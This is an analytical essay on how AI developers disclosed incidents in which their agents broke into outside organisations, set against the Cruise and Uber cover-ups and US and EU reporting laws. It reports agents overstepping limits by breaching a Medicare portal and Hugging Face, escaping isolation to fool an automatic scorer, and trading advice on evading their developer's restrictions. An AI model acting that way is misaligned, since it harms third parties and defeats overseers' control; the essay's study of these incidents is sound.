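Anthropic disclosed its first cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that two Claude models and an internal one had broken into three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed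 a fourth case in September. The July account was therefore incomplete, but Anthropic may not have known about the fourth case then.

Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found any.

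Meta disclosed a case on August 5, the day OpenAI's staff spoke at Black Hat. Google's case came from a May test of its Gemini model, and the company confirmed it in September after a press report. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* groups the three companies' cases as agents entering external systems without explicit authorisation.

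Anthropic and Meta both disclosed incidents within about two weeks of OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's review suggests this was partly because the Hugging Face attack prompted companies to search their own records. The attack may also have made disclosure less damaging, because a company attracts less attention when it admits to an incident shortly after a rival has admitted to a worse one.

### Cruise's robotaxi

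On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders and members of the legal team, knew before that day's meetings with government officials. In the meetings, Cruise's staff played the full video, or tried to, but did not mention the dragging, because they expected officials to see it for themselves. In three meetings, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly.

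Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Cruise's press office told journalists that the other driver had caused the crash and that Cruise's car had braked. It kept giving this account after colleagues knew about the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the whole video. Quinn Emanuel's finding about the bad connections could explain why the two sides remembered the meeting differently, but it doesn't excuse Cruise's staff, who could have told officials what had happened.

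Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. It criticised their judgement and their "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find evidence establishing that they intended to deceive anyone. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid prosecution.

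Cruise also paid the federal regulator $1.5 million and the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. In December the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

### Uber's payment to its hackers

In the autumn of 2016, two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber users, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. On November 14 they emailed the company's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and asked for money. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Uber's security because of a smaller breach in 2014.

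Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but the company did not tell the commission or the people whose data the hackers had taken. It paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people who find and report flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

Dara Khosrowshahi succeeded Kalanick in 2017. After an internal investigation, he disclosed the breach on November 21 of that year and dismissed Sullivan. According to prosecutors, Sullivan had misled Khosrowshahi too, by removing important details from a summary that his own staff had prepared.

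At his trial, Sullivan's lawyers argued that he had protected users by getting the hackers to delete the data, and that Uber's legal department was responsible for deciding whether to disclose the breach. In October 2022 the jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation. On appeal, Sullivan argued among other things that the agreements had given the hackers permission after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument and upheld both convictions in March 2025.

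Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Uber's late disclosure may also have harmed outsiders, because the same hackers went on to attack other companies. If Uber had reported them in November 2016, the police might have caught them sooner.

### The delays compared

A blank in the table means the date is unknown. The figures for the wiki are based on the assumption that OpenAI learned of it on June 21, when someone on its network visited the site.

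| Case | Event | Company learned of it | Made public | Days from event to knowledge | Days from knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki | May 24, 2026 | June 21, 2026 (inferred) | September 4, 2026, by Reuters and the researchers | 28 | 75 |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | August 11, 2026 | September 23, 2026 (US date), by Australia's prime minister | 54 | 43 |
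| Google, Gemini test | May 2026 | | September 2026, after a press report | | |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April 2026 | | July 30, 2026, by the company | | |
| Anthropic, fourth case | | | September 2026, by the company | | |
| Meta | | | August 5, 2026, by the company | | |
| Cruise | October 2, 2023 | October 3, 2023 | October 24, 2023, by California | 1 | 21 |
| Uber | From October 13, 2016 | November 14, 2016 | November 21, 2017, by the company | 32 | 372 |

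OpenAI notified Australia 83 days after the breach by either country's calendar. News reports often say 84 because they count from an American date to an Australian one. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for the first 54 days. Better monitoring could have shortened that period, while the other 29 days depended on what OpenAI did with the information. Outsiders usually cannot separate the two periods, because only the company knows when it found out. Google, for example, might have taken months to discover its problem and confirmed it within days, or the reverse.

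OpenAI said it disclosed the Hugging Face attack quickly, but not the wiki, because the attack had affected security. But the Medicare breach was also a security incident, and OpenAI took 29 days to notify the victim and left the announcement to the Australian government. Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, while nobody in Australia was looking for any. This is consistent with companies disclosing sooner when they expect somebody else to expose them, though OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, which could also have slowed it down.

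### Losses from the incident and losses from the handling

The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding the breach, and nobody had charged him with allowing it. Uber probably paid most of its $148 million settlement for how it handled the breach, too. The states complained mainly that the company had waited a year to notify people, though they also objected to its weak security.

With Cruise, it is harder to separate the consequences of poor disclosure from those of the crash itself. Cruise was fined about $2.1 million for how it handled disclosure, including a false report. The suspension of its California permits cost far more. The department suspended them because it concluded both that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were not safe for the public. It might have suspended them after a car dragged a pedestrian even if Cruise had described the crash accurately. General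 Motors' decision to stop funding robotaxis also had commercial reasons, such as the cost of expanding the business and growing competition.

Cruise would probably have kept its regulators' trust if it had been candid. A company can fix a dangerous fault and ask for its permit back, but a regulator that suspects it of hiding footage has less reason to believe that the repair works.

In the Medicare case, the breach did little damage, and most of the anger was about the delay and the choice of mailbox. But any break-in by an AI agent at a national health scheme would have made headlines, so OpenAI would have faced some inquiry even if it had phoned the minister on August 12. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes Medicare as a prized institution and notes that Australians were already wary of AI.

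The wiki caused even less direct harm. It hurt OpenAI mainly by giving people a reason to doubt the company's other accounts, including the technical report it had published nine days earlier, and nobody has estimated the financial cost of that doubt.

OpenAI's largest visible expense is the search for further incidents. In the week before the Australian hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. At that rate, five days of searching costs more than all of Cruise's penalties combined. Unless it had chosen not to search, OpenAI would have faced this expense however quickly it disclosed the incidents.

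### The cases that nobody exposed

We know about these cases because concealment failed, so they are poor evidence of how often it fails. Five exposed cases could come from ten companies that each had a 50% chance of exposure, or from 500 that each had a 1% chance. In the terms of the earlier worked example, we can learn something from these cases about S, the extra cost of being caught, but almost nothing about p, the chance of being caught.

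The cases that were exposed are also unusual. OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages on a public website, many of them under names that included "OpenAI". If the agents had used neutral names, the researchers would have found it harder to identify the company, as the volunteers found with most of the other sites. Cruise had shown its video to several agencies that could compare what they had seen. At Uber, the secret lasted until the company had a new chief executive who had played no part in keeping it, and it might have lasted longer if Kalanick had stayed.

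Some incidents stay secret for a long time. A human hacker stole information about OpenAI's technologies, and the company told its employees in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. The public learned about the theft from the press in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Any count of failed cover-ups during the roughly 15 months in between would have omitted this case.

Records regulators obtain give a better idea of how many incidents stay hidden. If the figures reported from California's complaint are right, OpenAI had made public about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. But this doesn't show how many of the rest would have stayed secret, since OpenAI may have been planning to publish some, and others may have been too minor for anyone to notice.

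The more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has notified could help to answer this question by saying whether they had detected the agents before OpenAI contacted them. If only five had, that would suggest that victims rarely discover such intrusions on their own and that a company could expect to keep most of them secret, whereas staying silent would be much riskier if 60 had.

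## Whom does the law require a company to tell, and by when?

The main American and European reporting laws probably did not require OpenAI to tell the public about the German wiki, or to tell Services Australia about its portal. The laws written for AI require companies to report mainly deaths, injuries and enormous losses, and the reports go to a government office that keeps most of the details confidential. A US securities rule requires public disclosure, but only from listed companies and only when an incident matters to investors.

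| Rule | Clock starts when | Deadline | Recipient | What is published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Yearly anonymised summary for the legislature, from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
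| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one did | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or a public safety agency | Yearly report on AI safety risks | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
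| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Yearly anonymised summary for the legislature, the first by January 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
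| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No starting point specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing as a rule | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing as a rule | None of its own |
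| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the data learns of the breach | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority | Nothing as a rule | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |
| US Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Securities and Exchange Commission | The filing itself | No fixed amount |

### California, New York and Illinois

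California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident that they must report:

- Somebody accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
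- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

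Deception is therefore the only event that companies must report even if it causes no harm. An agent breaking into another company and copying its files is not, by itself, a critical safety incident. Press summaries can make the law sound broader. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that companies must generally report unauthorised access or loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages", but for these events the statute mentions only death and bodily injury.

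A California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident. Under the enacted text, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. An unfinished investigation is still a weak excuse for missing the deadline, because the state's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, and the developer can file an amended report when it learns more.

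The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request because, the legislature said, they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, lawmakers, other state agencies and the federal government. Members of the public can also file reports, so the researchers who found the German wiki could have reported it to the state without OpenAI's help. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public.

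Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million. CalMatters (2025) reports that the same $1 million maximum applies when a company violates its own published safety framework. OpenAI has been spending that much every two days on its search for further incidents. A fine of this size would hardly change the earlier calculation of whether a company benefits from staying silent, although the loss of trust from a state lawsuit could do the company far more harm than the fine.

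SB 53 also restricts what companies say voluntarily. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can lawfully say nothing to the public about many incidents, but it takes a legal risk if it publishes a reassuring account that leaves out the worst part.

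New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, which Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says was among the most contentious points in the negotiations. The law firm says the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes a second trigger, which starts the clock when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Without the second trigger, a company could postpone the deadline by postponing its decision.

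New York lawmakers weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. They brought key definitions closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, incident reports let the government monitor models whose advanced capabilities may threaten the public. The state can monitor the models without publishing the reports.

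Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four categories of incident as California's law, so it leaves out most near misses, although the Daily Herald says developers will have to report any incidents that "could cause harm". The Act bases the reporting duty on the reasonable-belief test and does not mention a formal determination. From 2028, large developers must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their published frameworks, including their procedures for handling incidents.

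Neither New York nor Illinois lets private individuals sue a developer for failing to report. If the Attorney General does not act, a company harmed by an unreported incident would need other legal grounds to sue.

### The European deadlines

The EU has three sets of rules that news reports sometimes confuse. One of them, Article 55 of the AI Act, covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

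The deadlines for these models come from the general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They can send an initial report and add detail later. As The Next Web notes, OpenAI has signed the full code, including the safety chapter, which has applied since August 2025.

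Article 73 of the Act also sets deadlines of two, ten and 15 days, which may explain some of the confusion. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the rules for those systems apply, their providers will report to national market surveillance authorities. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches appears only in the code.

A signatory that misses the five-day deadline has not automatically broken the Act, but the European Commission could treat the lateness as evidence that the company failed to report without undue delay. The potential fine, 3% of annual revenue, is far larger than in the United States. For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, it would be €1.5 billion.

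### Personal data and listed companies

Two older kinds of rule apply to AI companies as to any other business. Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The organisation can supply the details in stages, but it must explain why if it takes longer than 72 hours to notify the authority. A separate article covers notice to the people affected.

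The duty falls on the organisation that decides how and why the data is used. If an AI agent broke into a German hospital's records, the hospital would have to notify the authority, and its 72 hours would begin when it learned of the breach. If the agent's developer knew first and said nothing, it would delay the hospital's report but would not necessarily break Article 33. Regulators might argue, however, that the developer had become responsible for any data its agent copied.

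Since December 2023, US securities law has required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident publicly, under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The US Attorney General can allow a delay in disclosure for national security or public safety.

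The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the company's own information systems or the information on them. If a listed developer's agent breaks into someone else's network, the developer may not have to file under Item 1.05, even though the attack ran through its computers. The victim may have to file if it is listed. OpenAI is still private, so the rule does not apply to it.

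### Applying the rules to the wiki and the Medicare portal

The table below applies these rules to the two cases. As in the earlier comparison of delays, OpenAI's discovery dates are June 21 (inferred) for the wiki and August 11 for the Medicare breach. The dates for New York and Illinois are hypothetical because neither state's law was in force.

| Rule | Wiki: did the clock start? | Wiki: deadline if it did | Medicare: did the clock start? | Medicare: deadline if it did |
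|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Arguable | July 6 | Probably not | August 26 |
| New York and Illinois | Arguable | June 24 | Probably not | August 14 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | Doubtful | June 26 | Arguable | August 16 |
| GDPR, Article 33 | No, on the known facts | | No | |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | No, OpenAI is not listed | | No, OpenAI is not listed | |

Nobody died or was injured because of the wiki, so under SB 53 only the deception category could apply. The agents swapped advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing, and they were supposed to be looking up facts, not taking a test designed to bring out deception. The remaining question is whether their behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

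OpenAI could reasonably argue that posts on a dormant website fell far short of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. A critic could answer that the law lists evading a developer's control among the possible causes of a catastrophe, and that thousands of posts over several weeks were evidence of such evasion. The statute sets no threshold for a material increase in risk. OpenAI probably had the better argument on June 21, but its argument was weaker after July 20, when the company learned that other agents had broken into Hugging Face.

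If the reporting period began on June 21, California should have received a report by July 6, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by June 24. Officials could then have asked OpenAI what other agents were doing, though SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no explicit power to stop a test.

The Medicare agent did break into a system, but its case fits SB 53 less well. It caused no injuries, and the controls it got around belonged to Services Australia. Unless it also deceived OpenAI, none of the four categories applies. California therefore probably doesn't require a company to report a break-in at a national health scheme, though it might require a report when an agent tries to hide from its developer, even if the agent never touches anyone else's computer. Although this does little to help an agency that needs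 to fix its website, it makes some sense for a law about catastrophe, because a model that can hide from its developer may be more dangerous later.

The EU code has a category for cyberattacks, so the Medicare case fits it better, but OpenAI would point out that the breach happened in Australia, that the deputy prime minister called its impact relatively minor, and that an internal agent carried it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains its compliance with the code and SB 53, says the company's risk processes apply to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Even if OpenAI had accepted that the five-day deadline applied, it would have reported to officials in Brussels, who might have warned Australia. These rules did not require OpenAI to warn Australia itself.

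The wiki incident falls under the code's cybersecurity category only if tampering with a site that anyone can edit counts as a serious breach. OpenAI rejected Lukasz Olejnik's description of the activity as attempted hacking, but it still sent the European Commission an incident report. It may have thought the code applied, or it may have reported voluntarily to avoid an argument.

On the known facts, neither case triggered the GDPR's deadline for reporting a breach. No one has reported that the agents obtained personal data from the wiki, and the Medicare portal was an Australian government site that held totals for researchers to use.

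The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to a reportable incident in California. The agents got around OpenAI's isolation measures, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' aim was to fool the automatic scorer. The exception for tests may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability, not to get agents to deceive OpenAI. If the attack qualified, OpenAI had until August 4 to file a report, and its public statement of July 21 did not replace that report. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

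### OpenAI's own rules

Most of these duties depend on the company's own assessment of what happened. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is. They then investigate, and analyse whether any law requires a report or whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". A regulator can challenge a decision not to report only if it finds out about the incident some other way.

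After the wiki story, OpenAI promised to write rules for incidents that the law does not clearly cover. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the company was developing a framework for "consequential misalignment incidents". News reports in September put its deadlines at six business days for cases ready to disclose and 12 for minor investigations.

These limits are short, but OpenAI's staff decide whether an incident is consequential, whether an investigation is minor and when a case is ready to disclose. In the Medicare case, six business days from discovery would have ended on August 19, and 12 would have ended on August 27. OpenAI says it needed longer than that to investigate. If the six days begin only when the company considers a case ready, it could have taken just as long and still met its own deadline.

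A stricter rule could run the deadline from discovery and require a short first notice, with updates at fixed intervals. The state laws already work roughly like this, since a developer can amend its first report. OpenAI would sometimes have to publish a finding that turned out to be wrong, like its first explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the public would at least know that an incident had happened and was still being investigated by the company.

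Voluntary deadlines could also become enforceable. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published safety framework, and OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. If OpenAI added its disclosure deadlines to that document, California could seek a penalty when the company missed one. OpenAI could later weaken the deadlines, but it would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

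### The dispute over mandatory reporting

OpenAI now asks for more regulation than it did a year ago. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but in August 2026 it asked California to go further by requiring developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing. In a September 9 post, Lehane also called for mandatory federal rules and said the company supports all three state laws.

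Under the most specific proposal in Lehane's post, a developer would have to give affected parties prompt written notice if, during development or evaluation, its model got around another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would probably also cover the Medicare breach, since the agent read non-public files, unless a company could argue that an internal research task was neither development nor evaluation. It might not cover the wiki, because anyone could post there. The proposal also sets no deadline for "prompt" notice, and in the Australian case OpenAI took 29 days to send an email.

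For other serious incidents, Lehane supports federal reporting but says OpenAI is still working out which ones to include. Deciding this is the hardest part of drafting such a law. A narrow definition would miss cases like the wiki, while a broad one could produce more reports than officials can review. If a developer ran a billion agent tasks and one in a million involved some unauthorised step, it would have 1,000 incidents and might report them all for fear of penalties. A regulator could reduce the problem by requesting individual reports only when an agent entered another organisation's systems or evaded monitoring, and totals for everything else.

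Some critics worry about the cost to smaller companies. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a regulatory "moat" if they eventually applied to more developers, because start-ups would need extra staff, technology and internal policies. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly warned California's governor that early-stage teams often could not absorb such costs. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary.

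His objection is stronger against constant monitoring, which requires engineers and computing power, than against reporting. The state laws require reports only from developers that have used enormous amounts of computing power, and they penalize only those with revenue above $500 million. Lehane also wants federal requirements to cover only a few well-funded laboratories. A short initial report would cost such companies very little compared with the investigation they would presumably carry out anyway.

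Large developers have a more practical complaint about differing state rules. From January 2027, a single incident could require reports to three states, two within 72 hours and the third within 15 days. Lehane hopes that states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt. California and Illinois both allow a developer to follow a designated federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

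A report to the federal government might not become public. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI on September 10 and said that "the American people deserve to know the details" of the Hugging Face attack and other cases of models going rogue. A confidential federal filing would not satisfy that demand. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the same day that federal cybersecurity agencies get immediate access to information they could use to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. Officials could act on that information without publishing it.

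A law could require a confidential report within days and a public account once the affected party had fixed the flaw. This would avoid giving attackers a description of a flaw they could still exploit. But somebody would have to decide when publication is safe, and both the company and an embarrassed victim may prefer to wait.

Congress was not close to passing any such law in the autumn. Members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in July. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, with Representative Greg Casar sponsoring the House version. Neither bill had become law by early October. Lehane described several other proposals as "taking shape" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

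Congress's record gives little reason to expect it to act quickly. ABC News notes that Congress did little to follow up a bipartisan report on AI in 2024, and that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled. California's legislature has moved faster, passing four AI bills that OpenAI endorsed on September 9 as they headed to the governor. They cover independent safety assessments, auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA. As Lehane describes them, none would set a new deadline for reporting an incident.

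## What is owed to the people and organisations affected?

After an incident, a company may owe a warning to people and organisations that can still protect themselves. It may also owe those already harmed an explanation of what happened, and help or money to recover. The new AI reporting laws provide little of this, because the reports go to governments.

A warning is useful only while the recipient can act on it, so a company usually has to send it before finishing its investigation. An explanation has to be accurate, and preparing one can take weeks. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held back the warning until its explanation was ready, and a faulty portal stayed online for an extra month.

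### Warning, explaining and repairing

The ethical case for a warning is that the company knows of a risk that the affected person doesn't. If it knows that someone's password has been compromised, for example, it can prevent harm with almost no effort by telling the owner. The case is stronger still if the company's own agent took the password.

American courts have traditionally cared more about who created the danger. A bystander generally has no legal duty to warn a stranger, but someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to warn customers about dangers in a product, and in many states this includes dangers they discover after the sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the case law, sets four conditions for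 a duty to warn after a sale:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people at risk, and they probably don't know about it.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

By August 11, OpenAI arguably met most of these conditions in the Medicare case. It knew about the flaw, knew which agency ran the portal, and could have emailed a warning with almost no effort. The harm may not have been substantial, since the portal held only totals. But a court would probably not apply this test, because OpenAI had not sold Services Australia anything, the rules mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, and Australian law may well govern the case. An agency whose files an AI agent has read may therefore have a weaker legal claim to a warning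 than the buyer of a faulty product.

Individuals in the EU have a clearer right when a breach involves their personal data. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, an organisation must tell people about a breach "without undue delay" if it is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The notice must describe in plain language the breach, its likely consequences and the organisation's response, and give a contact. The organisation need not notify people if encryption made the data unreadable or if later measures removed the high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the organisation can make a public announcement instead.

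The Article 34 duty to inform the people affected falls on the organisation responsible for the data, as does the duty to notify the authorities. If an AI agent copied a hospital's records, Article 34 would therefore help the patients only if the hospital detected the agent or the developer told the hospital.

Medicine has the most developed rules on explaining incidents to the people affected. American Medical News (2010) quotes the American Medical Association's ethics code, under which doctors must disclose what happened when a patient suffers serious complications that "may have resulted from a physician's error", so a doctor can't wait until the error is certain. *Improving disclosure of medical error through educational program as a first step* describes guidance from the National Quality Forum, a US standards body. The doctor should explain what happened and what it could mean for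 the patient, promise an investigation, report its findings to the patient and apologise or express regret. In England, healthcare providers have had a legal duty of candour since 2014, which requires them to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and follow up in writing.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, reports published under OpenAI's new disclosure framework will include what happened, any harms and how OpenAI discovered the misalignment. But these reports are for the general public, and an affected party will also want to know things like which files the agent opened on the party's server and whether anyone still has copies.

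The duty to repair rests on responsibility for the harm. A developer chooses to run its tests and benefits from the results, so it seems unfair to leave outsiders to repair the damage. A victim could sue for negligence, though courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a violation of the regulation. American computer crime law lets some victims sue an intruder, but it generally requires intentional access. If no human ordered the break-in, a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

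Repair can take forms other than money. OpenAI reports that during the July attack, some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data on Hugging Face into a public dataset. The data's owners would want the copy taken down and a list of who had downloaded it.

The company has a duty to warn the people and organisations affected, to explain the incident to them and to repair the harm. An invited investigator did not cause the harm, so it has no duty to repair it, and it usually explains the incident only through a report on agreed terms. But the investigator may know about a danger that the victims don't, so the ethical case for warning them applies to it too.

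### An investigator who finds an unwarned victim

Suppose a company invites an investigator to read transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, and the investigator finds that an AI agent copied working passwords from a small clinic. The company has not told the clinic, and the agreement forbids the investigator from telling it.

The California Supreme Court considered a similar conflict for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking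 confidentiality. A court might not extend this duty to cases involving stolen passwords, or to an investigator who has no comparable relationship with the company.

Professional codes allow exceptions to confidentiality too, but they differ on how bad the harm must be:

- **Doctors.** Under the American Medical Association's code, they may break confidence if a patient will probably inflict serious physical harm on an identifiable person.
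- **Engineers.** Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify the client and any other appropriate authority.
- **Auditors.** Under the international code of ethics for accountants, they may report a client to an authority immediately if it is about to break the law in a way that would substantially harm investors, creditors, employees or the public.
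- **Computing professionals.** The Association for Computing Machinery's code asks its members to report risks that might cause harm, and accepts that they may have to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. It also cautions that misguided reports can do harm themselves.

The doctors' exception would rarely cover a stolen password, although it might if the password belonged to a clinic and controlled patients' treatment. The engineers' exception is broader because it includes property. The auditors' exception requires a breach of the law, and as the Medicare case shows, a company can leave a victim unwarned without clearly breaking any reporting law. People who evaluate AI systems have no licensing body to tell them which standard applies.

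The investigator should first press the company in writing and make sure the message reaches someone with authority to act. The company may have missed the problem. In July, the leaders of OpenAI's security response did not know what another team had seen in May.

If the company does nothing, the investigator should set a deadline based on how quickly somebody could misuse the information. A day is a long time to wait if passwords still work, but a few weeks may be reasonable if the victim has already fixed the flaw and needs an explanation more than a warning.

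After the deadline, the investigator can go to a regulator or a national cybersecurity agency, which can warn the clinic without telling everyone else. US law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection may not help an investigator who has found something dangerous but legal. The agency might also be slow or decide the matter is outside its remit.

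Withdrawing from the investigation protects the investigator's reputation but leaves the clinic's passwords exposed. Under the accountants' code, withdrawal is not a substitute for other necessary steps. An investigator who resigns publicly puts some pressure on the company, but the clinic still won't know it is the victim.

Publication comes last because it can alert attackers as well as the clinic. Before publishing, the investigator could tell the clinic privately which passwords to change and leave out everything else about the company. This would still breach the agreement, but it would reveal much less than publication.

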